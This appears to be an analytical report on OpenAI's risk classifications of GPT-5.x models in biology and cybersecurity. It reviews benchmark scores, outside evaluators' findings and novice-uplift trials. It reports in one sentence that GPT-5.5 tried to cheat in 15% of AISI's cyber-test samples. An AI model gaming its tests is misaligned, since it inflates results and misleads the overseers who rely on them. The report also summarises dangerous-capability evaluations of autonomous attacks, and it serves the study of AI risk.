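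The new model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, and its predecessor scored 87%. If OpenAI's cut-off for consistency is a score on this test, the predecessor fell short of it and the new model reached it by scoring three percentage points higher.

This classification was a precaution too. OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient, since the simulated networks had few of the defences of a hardened target. The model solved none of the longer, more realistic attack scenarios that Irregular ran separately. OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" High. Altman left out that qualification in a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

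A month later, on 5 March, OpenAI applied the High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to receive them. OpenAI repeated in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it could not be certain the model had the abilities in the definition.

### What was already in force in April 2026

The table shows how OpenAI classified its main models from o3 to GPT-5.5 Instant. "Treated as High" includes the precautionary cases.

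| Model | Date | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Treated as High (first) | Below High |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November 2025 | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | Treated as High | Below High |
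| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High (first) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High |
| *Altman's Axios interview* | *6 April 2026* | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High, below Critical |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High |

When Altman spoke, OpenAI had already been applying its High safeguards for almost nine months in biology and two months in cybersecurity, so the April warnings cannot have been advance notice that its models were about to reach High.

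The level did not change that month either. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was better at cybersecurity than GPT-5.4, and it increased its safeguards but kept the same classification. High covers a wide range of ability, so a model can improve a good deal and still be classified as High. OpenAI stated that GPT-5.5 was below Critical in cybersecurity. In biology it gave the level as High, which implies that the model was below Critical, but did not state this explicitly.

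GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's fast models that the company treated as High in either biology or cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity classification came from tests at the model's highest reasoning setting, where it roughly matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, although users would get a low setting. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology even though it scored below both the other models and the expert threshold on one test, which involved finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI later gave the GPT-5.6 models the same two classifications.

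### Altman's words beside the definitions

Altman agreed that a "world-shaking" cyberattack was possible within the year. Although the phrase suggests Critical, a High model could be enough for such an attack. Neither level's definition sets a minimum size for an attack. When OpenAI planned High-level safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had in mind long campaigns with "large-scale financial or geopolitical impact". It had also studied past cyber incidents that involved severe harm. In each one, the attackers had needed to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish and work consistently, the same skills that the three tests described above measure. If a criminal gang used a High model to run a familiar kind of ransomware against several hundred hospitals at once, most people would call the attack world-shaking even though its methods were not new.

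In the December 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that High meant models able to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The definition of Critical also mentions zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, but it requires much more, so even a serious attack using one would not show that a model was Critical.

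Altman's remark about novel pathogens is harder to reconcile with the definitions, because only the Critical level covers new threats. Heidecke had said ten months earlier that AI was not yet creating new threats, and OpenAI had kept its biology classification at High since the release of ChatGPT agent.

### Later models, other companies' models or loose speech

For cyberattacks, the sources best support reading Altman's answer as a forecast. He was talking about the next year, and the same month OpenAI told security professionals to expect more capable models within a few months. It had also given advance warning of a threshold twice before. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, well within that year, is consistent with a forecast but doesn't show that Altman expected it in April. Unlike OpenAI's earlier forecasts, his answer neither named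 a level nor described what the company was doing to prepare.

Altman's remark about biology is harder to read as a forecast about OpenAI's own models. No source from that spring shows OpenAI predicting that one of its models would soon reach Critical in biology. Altman said in the interview that he was worried about open-source models, so his remark was mainly about the industry. It also matches OpenAI's June 2025 warning that "not all organizations will take the same precautions" and that biological capabilities might soon be widely accessible. Anthropic had already added its own precautions when it released Claude 4 that May. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published two months after the interview, similarly described advanced biology capabilities as "increasingly available across the scientific ecosystem".

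The same reading applies to cyberattacks, though less directly. In December 2025 OpenAI expected that misuse "may be viable from any frontier model in the industry", and in February 2026 it expected powerful cyber capabilities to spread rapidly. In the interview, Altman proposed a joint effort by security companies, platforms and governments, which makes more sense if OpenAI could not remove the danger by controlling its own products.

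However, open models do not explain why Altman used the word "novel", because they have generally trailed the best closed ones. An open model as good as GPT-5.4 might help a beginner copy a known agent, which is the High case. To help a group create a dangerous new pathogen, an open model would probably need an ability that OpenAI had not found in its own models, unless the group's own experts supplied most of the skill. So Altman was either looking further ahead than he made clear or using "novel" loosely.

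One adjective from a 22-minute conversation is not enough to support a claim about Critical, because the wording was quite likely loose. Two months earlier, Altman had said "hits" in place of "cannot rule out", and OpenAI staff had left "known" out of their explanation of High.

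## What evidence placed GPT-5.5 at High in biology and not at Critical?

Seventeen days after Altman's interview appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Outside testers already had early versions on the day of the interview. The model's biology results are therefore the best public measure of what OpenAI's own models could do when Altman spoke about terrorist groups and novel pathogens.

In the system card, OpenAI wrote only that it was "continuing to treat" GPT-5.5 as High, and then reported seven tests. It did not say what combination of results would have moved the model up or down a level, so readers have to judge for themselves what each test contributes.

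### The seven tests

Four of the tests measure how well a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. The other three cover biochemistry and the design of proteins and DNA. The table also includes GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model run with roughly ten times as much computing power. In April, OpenAI showed several of these scores only as charts. It published the figures in June in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology.

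| Test | What it measures | Size | Comparison | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Explaining failed virology experiments, using text and images | 350 questions | 22.1% (median expert) | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Fixing serious errors in published procedures | 108 questions | 54% (expert consensus) | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Know-how that people usually pick up from colleagues or practice | Not stated | 80% (expert consensus) | 78.3% | 81.7% |
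| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing subtle errors in unpublished procedures | 156 questions on 52 procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Biochemistry knowledge | General understanding of molecules and reactions | Not stated | A 30% jump over GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 39.3% |
| Protein binding | Picking out the one protein in five that binds to its target | 43 targets, 492 sites | 50% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
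| DNA design | Designing DNA that binds known proteins, in competition with a free program | 550 prompts | 80% win rate | 13.8% | 16.5% |

"Above expert level" can mean quite different things from one test to the next, because some human baselines are harder to beat than others. Half of experts score above the median expert, while a consensus score presumably combines a whole group's answers and is much harder to match.

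### Laboratory troubleshooting and the High level

The four troubleshooting tests are mainly evidence about the High threshold, because novices' experiments tend to fail for reasons they can't identify. A model that can identify those reasons would give novices part of the expertise they lack.

GPT-5.5 beat the human comparison most easily on virology. The questions have several correct answers and a correct response must include all of them, which helps explain why the median expert scored only 22.1%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that these virologists answered questions within their own areas of expertise. The best model in the study that introduced the test scored 43.8%. GPT-5.5 scored about ten points higher, but every model OpenAI compared it with also beat the median expert, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, noticed a slight fall from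 GPT-5.4. This result supports keeping GPT-5.5 at the same level as its predecessors, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is more dangerous than they are.

TroubleshootingBench is more informative. PhD scientists wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. The procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. OpenAI gave the test to 12 other experts and set its indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score. With so few people, the threshold depends on two or three people's scores, but GPT-5.5 beat it by nearly eight points. GPT-5.4 had scored about 36%, according to Mowshowitz, which is roughly level with the threshold.

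The ProtocolQA result is hard to reconcile with this. ProtocolQA should be the easier test, because its procedures are published and its errors are "egregious", yet GPT-5.5 scored lower on it. The model also fell well short of the 54% that 19 PhD scientists reached by consensus. The tougher human baseline explains part of the gap with the scientists, but not the model's lower score. The graders may have been stricter, or the model may propose a subtle fault when the real one is obvious. OpenAI did not comment on the difference.

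On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.5 scored just below the expert consensus of 80%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored just above it. OpenAI wrote the questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published them. They cover all five stages of making a biological weapon, which makes this the test closest to the actual threat. Models sometimes refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated each score with every refusal counted as correct. The gaps of one or two points are too small to show whether either model is better or worse than the experts, especially when the treatment of refusals could change them.

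None of these four tests involved a novice, so OpenAI has to infer that a beginner will get further with a model that can diagnose a failed experiment as well as an expert can. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that companies could once use biology tests to help rule out risks because models scored below experts. Models now beat experts on most such tests, and a high score doesn't show whether a model would help a novice. This fits OpenAI's wording, since the results don't establish that GPT-5.5 gives novices meaningful help but leave OpenAI little basis for saying that it doesn't.

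### Design tests and the Critical level

At Critical, OpenAI is concerned instead with experts who make something new. OpenAI wrote that offensive capabilities probably require expert knowledge of how a protein or gene's sequence determines its function. The three remaining tests check for signs of that knowledge, some better than others.

The biochemistry test is the least direct evidence, because OpenAI described the skills it measures as correlated with biological risk but not directly contributing to it. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if the score jumped 30% from one model to the next, and the score rose from 30.97% to 32.32% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI measured that rise as 1.35 percentage points, so a model would need to score about 61% to trigger an investigation. If the 30% were a relative increase, GPT-5.5 would still be far below it, but GPT-5.5 Pro would come close,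 with a gain of about 27% over GPT-5.4 Thinking. That comparison may overstate the progress, because OpenAI gave no score for GPT-5.4 Pro, an omission that Mowshowitz also criticised.

A trigger based on the previous model could also miss gradual progress, because a series of models could each improve by ten points without setting it off. OpenAI had worried about this kind of progress when it classified ChatGPT agent.

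In the protein-binding test, the model is given five very similar proteins that specialised software rates as likely to bind to a target. Only one does, but the model isn't told how many to look for. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 50% because errors compound over the many steps of an experiment, so it expects a real change in what people can do only once models get each step right fairly often. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, down from 3.46% for GPT-5.4.

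Those scores are surprisingly low. OpenAI appears to have counted a success if the model was right at least once in four attempts. By that rule, someone who knew there was exactly one binder and guessed at random would succeed about 59% of the time, which is above the line for concern. GPT-5.5 presumably named several proteins, or none, in most of its answers. It therefore failed the task as OpenAI set it, and in a real project nobody would tell it the number of binders either. However, the score is weak evidence about how much the model knows, and the fall from 3.46% may reflect a change in how it answers.

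The DNA test compares the model with a simple program that anyone can download. GPT-5.5 beat the program about one time in seven, and OpenAI's threshold was four times in five. The reasoning is sound for design alone, since an expert gains little from a model that designs DNA less well than a free tool. But an expert could also ask the model to choose and run the tool, which the test does not measure.

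No test in the system card had an expert try to design something with the model's help, and none covered full automation, the framework's other route to Critical. The case against a Critical rating therefore rests on the model's failure to show two or three skills that a more dangerous model would probably have. That is reasonable evidence when the scores are this far below the thresholds, but it would become much weaker if the scores rose.

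In June, OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had met the High threshold and was below Critical. It had not said this outright about GPT-5.5. The specialised GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5 or higher on most of the tests OpenAI gave both, so the judgement very likely applies to GPT-5.5 too. It applies less clearly to GPT-5.5 Pro, which did better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology.

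### What SecureBio and CAISI found

SecureBio, the nonprofit that had also tested ChatGPT agent, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. In its own report, SecureBio gave the later version's scores on four tests of knowledge:

- 52.0% on practical virology (322 questions);
- 56.2% on molecular biology methods;
- 64.7% on work with high-concern human pathogens;
- 53.2% on rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have (96 questions).

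The model outscored every human expert on all four, apart from one person who had answered only two of the rare-knowledge questions. It was the first OpenAI model to do so on virology. This result is not fully independent of OpenAI's own, because SecureBio also supplied the virology questions that OpenAI used, and the two scores are nearly the same.

SecureBio also tested the model on computer-based tasks. On three tasks, one of which involved programming a laboratory robot, it matched or beat GPT-5.4 and outperformed the median expert, but it did not beat the best scores of other models. The robot task was the closest any of these tests came to the automation route, and it covered only one procedure. Another nine tasks required the model to use specialised AI tools for protein design, which OpenAI's DNA test had left out. The model seemed about as good as other leading models, but it refused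 so often that SecureBio could conclude little. In some cases, it declined a task and then supplied much of what the task required.

OpenAI had turned off its content filters for SecureBio, but the model had still learned in training to refuse dangerous requests. A model's level depends on what it can do without safeguards, so those refusals may have made SecureBio's results on these tasks understate GPT-5.5's capability.

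Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions and were impressed by the models' reasoning. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the later version proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real study that was still unpublished. It also misread a published paper and repeated the mistake until an expert corrected it. The models usually kept to general principles on dangerous subjects and withheld practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit the help a novice could get, but that experienced people might still benefit from advice on research direction and where a project was likely to get stuck.

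SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", using "critical" in its ordinary sense, not as a reference to OpenAI's threshold. Still, the scientists who talked to the model at length were more concerned about help for experts than the design scores alone would suggest. They were cautious partly because they had not tried systematically to get around its refusals.

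OpenAI changed its summary of SecureBio's work after publishing it. OpenAI first wrote that the new models had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model. The current version describes their behaviour as consistent with GPT-5.4, in line with SecureBio's own report.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models before release, had access to a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often. It worked with other parts of the government to examine whether the model could give biology experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI reported that CAISI found no "broad increase" in such abilities compared with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse.

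CAISI's result is probably the best evidence against Critical, because CAISI looked at help for experts and had the less restricted model. But OpenAI published only a short summary, with no scores or scenarios, and the word "broad" leaves room for an increase in some narrower area. OpenAI already treated GPT-5 as High, so the finding suggests that GPT-5.5 stayed within the same range but doesn't show whether that range was safe.

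Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's assessments would have revealed a very large jump in ability. He was much less confident that they would catch a model that had become dangerous in one respect but stayed ordinary in others. The biology results support his doubt, since the three design tests cover only a small part of what an expert might want help with.

### Whether the scores translate into help for novices

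In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

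The study's design is unusually close to OpenAI's definition of High. The participants roughly match the company's description of a novice, and internet search without AI reasonably approximates the tools available in 2021.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The clearest was in cell culture, the routine work of keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less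 likely, to 2.62.

People in the AI group did tend to get further before they stopped. More of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. They trusted the models somewhat less as the weeks went by, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial's designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the process into separate tasks, so even the people who succeeded had not shown that they could run a whole project. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

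The trial's most important limitation as evidence about GPT-5.5 is that it ended in August 2025, eight months before the model came out. For most of the trial, the best OpenAI model available was o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The result is therefore consistent with OpenAI's classifications, but it can't show whether GPT-5.5 belonged at High.

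The trial does show that test scores can mislead. According to METR, o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities when the trial began. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, against 12% of the others, but the AI group did much worse than they predicted.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can get from text. Another is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, and found a good deal of support for the second explanation. One of the core tasks began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as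 choosing correctly, of whom only 12 finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had made workable choices. On that count, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count. They acknowledged that those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

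They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in 2025, and that the older models were much worse at handling badly written questions. If that is right, repeating the trial with GPT-5.5 might well show a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience.

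Other studies have found larger gains, mostly on tasks that people do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on long-form virology questions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The planning result is consistent with the American trial, because people can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out. Five people in that trial finished the core laboratory sequence without AI, so a novice's success with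 AI doesn't show that the AI was responsible.

A newer trial appeared in November 2026, but it was very small and involved no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI developer asked novices to write a plan, some using its own model, Beam, and others using a rival, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because both groups had an AI model, the trial could show only whether Beam added to the risk from existing models, which is not the comparison the High threshold requires. Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

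OpenAI reported no trial with novices among its biology results for GPT-5.5, and could hardly have finished one in time. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during it. METR proposed running such trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, and using them to check whether the quicker tests are still meaningful. By the time a trial of GPT-5.5 could have finished, OpenAI would have moved on to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model beat every earlier model on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

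A comparable trial for Critical would be harder still. Researchers would have to recruit teams of experts instead of students, and decide what counts as success in making something nobody has made before. They would also need much stricter oversight, because a successful team might produce the knowledge that the threshold is meant to contain.

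## What evidence placed GPT-5.5 at High in cybersecurity and not at Critical?

OpenAI could test for Critical much more directly in cybersecurity, because a model can search a copy of a real browser for flaws without putting the browser's users at risk. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a task close to the one in the definition of Critical, and the model failed. The evidence for High came from a broader set of results from OpenAI's own benchmarks and three outside evaluators.

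### OpenAI's three tests for High

OpenAI used the same three tests as it had for GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.5 came close to the maximum score on two of them. In the professional capture-the-flag challenges, the model gets a computer loaded with common security tools and has to chain at least two steps to reach the hidden text. GPT-5.5 did so well that OpenAI did not run the challenges on GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that on an expanded set of the hardest challenges, which left slightly more room for improvement, GPT-5.5 scored 88.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.7%. The gain was also small on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in open-source software. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%.

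OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, the set of real flaws in web applications. It told the model what to achieve but not which flaw to use, and withheld the applications' source code. The score is the average success rate on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than earlier models, but GPT-5.3-Codex had already scored 90%, and OpenAI's experts regard the flaws as fairly straightforward.

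The Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated networks, was more informative. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. One scenario that both earlier models had failed requires the model to find out how a network detects intruders and avoid setting off too many alarms. OpenAI attributed the improvement to GPT-5.5's persistence.

Under OpenAI's scoring, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. A model that succeeded one time in ten would pass about 81% of the time, even though an attacker relying on it would usually fail. In May, OpenAI republished the results without two scenarios that all three of the latest models had passed. GPT-5.5 passed 12 of the remaining 13.

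OpenAI listed the weaknesses of these tests in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant. In a capture-the-flag challenge, someone has planned the route in advance. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in those less useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems. The simulated networks have few defences. They also lack the clutter of a network in real use, which makes the best route easier to spot.

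### What the outside evaluators found

Irregular, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release. The table compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on the tests for which OpenAI published both models' figures at launch.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, expanded hard set | OpenAI | 83.7% | 88.1% |
| CyberGym | OpenAI | 79.0% | 81.8% |
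| Cyber Range, scenarios passed | OpenAI | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | Irregular | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Long attack scenarios, average success rate | Irregular | 9% | 26% |
| Expert exercises, solved within five attempts | AISI | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| Expert exercises, success on a single attempt | AISI | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 32-step attack on a simulated company network | AISI | Never completed | 1 of 10 attempts |

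Irregular's long scenarios show the largest change. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long scenarios Irregular gave it. GPT-5.5 solved most of the set, and each success cost 2.7 times less than with GPT-5.4. In Irregular's short exercises, which tested single skills, GPT-5.5 succeeded 98% of the time at simulated network attacks and 92% at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 54% at evading detection.

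Irregular concluded that the model gave novices and moderately skilled attackers significant help and could assist even highly skilled ones. It also believed GPT-5.5 "may remove some existing bottlenecks" to scaling attacks, by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. This wording closely follows OpenAI's definition of High, but adds "may" and "some". Irregular's main reservation was that GPT-5.5 was weak at operational security, which includes staying unnoticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the results as a measure of "assisted reasoning", not of how well the model would do in a real attack.

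GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate AISI had seen on its expert exercises when it allowed five attempts. The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 match 19 and 15 successes out of 21 (about 90% and 71%), which suggests that the whole difference came from about four exercises. The margins of error were wide, at about 13 points for GPT-5.5 and 20 for GPT-5.4, so the two ranges overlap.

The 32-step attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI built the simulated network around common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords, and the model began with access to it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and AISI judged from this that it might be able to attack small, weakly secured company networks by itself once someone had given it access. OpenAI's definition of High refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so this result alone wouldn't meet it. Irregular's findings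 are better evidence for High because they concern the other part of the definition, automated discovery and exploitation. GPT-5.5 failed to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system.

OpenAI later reported that AISI had seen GPT-5.5 try to cheat in 15% of its samples on cyber tests, but OpenAI did not say how AISI had scored those samples. Any unnoticed cheating would have inflated the results.

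In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag challenges and on a benchmark for discovering flaws, but OpenAI gave no scores. When CAISI's specialists tried the model on tasks such as exploiting flaws and choosing targets, they saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex. This seems to conflict with Irregular's figures, where the success rate on long scenarios nearly tripled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Both could be right if GPT-5.5 mainly improved at staying on task. That would make a large difference over a long unattended attack, but a specialist asking for help with one step at a time would hardly notice it.

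### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

A week after the release, AISI published a comparison of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that only about 40 organisations could use. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. But GPT-5.5 was ahead on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected.

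Later tests on the same material give a more mixed picture:

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step company network, 30 April | AISI | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 32-step company network, May, newer version of Mythos Preview | AISI | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" network, May, newer version of Mythos Preview | AISI | Not completed | 3 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, July | CAISI | 40.7% | 57.2% |
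| CTF-Archive, July | CAISI | 70.5% | 65.6% |

The published results for GPT-5.5 on the company network range from one to three successes in ten, perhaps because AISI tested different versions of the model or ran new sets of attempts. With so few attempts, even the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance. The result on Cooling Tower is clearer, because no model had completed that network before. Cooling Tower was presumably the industrial simulation that GPT-5.5 had failed, since AISI had only two such networks at the time.

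AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May figures and also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take an expert. In February, AISI had calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were both well above that trend. AISI could no longer measure either model properly because its tasks were too short. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. With a tight limit on how much text it could process, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview solved all six within the limit. The trend is less certain than the models' success on the tasks, because some of the expert times are estimates and there are so few long tasks.

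CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model that anyone can download, gives more precise figures because its tests are larger. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model receives a flawed version of the engine and the official fix, and scores higher for building a more powerful attack. Mythos Preview led on this test by more than 16 points, with a margin of error of about one point for each model. CAISI had switched off both companies' outer safeguards, but the models could still refuse requests as they had learned to in training, which could have lowered either score.

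"Nearly as good" therefore fairly described GPT-5.5's performance on AISI's tests in April, but Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2, the downloadable model, scored 21.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. That gap is a rough guide to how soon the open models that worried Altman might catch up.

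### The hardened-software test

To rule out Critical, OpenAI added a test called VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.5 looked for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model had the source code, a large amount of computing power, and a system that let it follow many lines of investigation at once for long periods. It had to choose where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a real flaw into an attack. A separate system checked its results in stages. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead and required reproducible evidence from the model before accepting that a flaw mattered for security.

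GPT-5.5 carried on research for several days, reproduced crashes and explained their causes. In its best runs it found credible signs of memory flaws in hardened software, and in some cases gained limited control over what the program did. But it never built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI reported that the model produced no functional exploit of critical severity in any of the projects "in standard configurations".

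According to OpenAI, the model had searched widely enough but was held back by poor judgement about which leads deserved more work and by difficulty in turning a crash into something an attacker could use. This fits CAISI's later finding that GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview most on building exploits.

OpenAI treated the result as evidence against Critical and as "important evidence that GPT-5.5 has High cybersecurity capability". The High finding is worded more firmly than OpenAI's precautionary statement about GPT-5.4 in March.

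### How strong the case against Critical was

OpenAI's definition of Critical requires working zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. GPT-5.5 produced none of the most severe kind, which alone was enough to keep it from meeting the definition. It also seems to have fallen far short on number, since even one or two successes would hardly have counted as many. The model had favourable conditions, because it could read the source code, which attackers often can't, and OpenAI wrote that the research campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time". If the supervisors were people, GPT-5.5 fell short even with more help than the definition allows.

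OpenAI did not publish the number of projects it tested, which makes it harder to judge how far GPT-5.5 fell short of Critical. If the model failed on all of ten projects, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% per project, at the usual 95% confidence level. It might then be able to break into 26 of every hundred comparable pieces of software, which most people would call many. With 50 failures in 50 projects, the upper limit would fall to about 6%. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that OpenAI chose the projects at random, which it surely did not. OpenAI may also require fewer successes for Critical than the word "many" suggests, judging by its later assessment of Astra.

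VulnLMP targeted only software whose source code was available, whereas many power stations, hospitals and banks depend on software whose source code is secret. A result on browsers is good evidence about some of the best-defended programs in the world, but weaker evidence about an old industrial controller that few people have examined.

OpenAI had less evidence about the other route to Critical, in which a model carries out a novel attack given only a general goal. No test in the system card had GPT-5.5 attempt such an attack against a defended network. OpenAI inferred that the model could not do this because it had limited success at finding and exploiting new flaws. That inference is reasonable for attacks that depend on new flaws, but VulnLMP did not cover the framework's other example of novelty, new methods of command and control.

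The definition also excludes human help, so the VulnLMP results are little guide to what a skilled attacker could do with GPT-5.5. The model had weak judgement, which an experienced hacker could supply. If the hacker chose the promising leads and left the rest to the model, the two might well succeed where the model alone had failed. That would be a serious danger, but OpenAI would still classify the model as High.

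OpenAI was also less cautious in its summary than in its account of its methods. In the summary it wrote that GPT-5.5 "does not have the capability" to develop the exploits in the definition, but in the next part of the system card it described all its results as a lower bound. AISI's results support that caution, because models were still improving on its simulated networks at the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

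Later work with GPT-5.5 suggests how far its abilities might exceed the lower bound. Irregular tested it on FrontierCyber, a newer benchmark that uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 challenges and none of the 12 hardest, which Irregular calls Elite. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, discovered zero-days in widely used systems, and that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. So GPT-5.5 could find serious unknown flaws in real products, although rarely.

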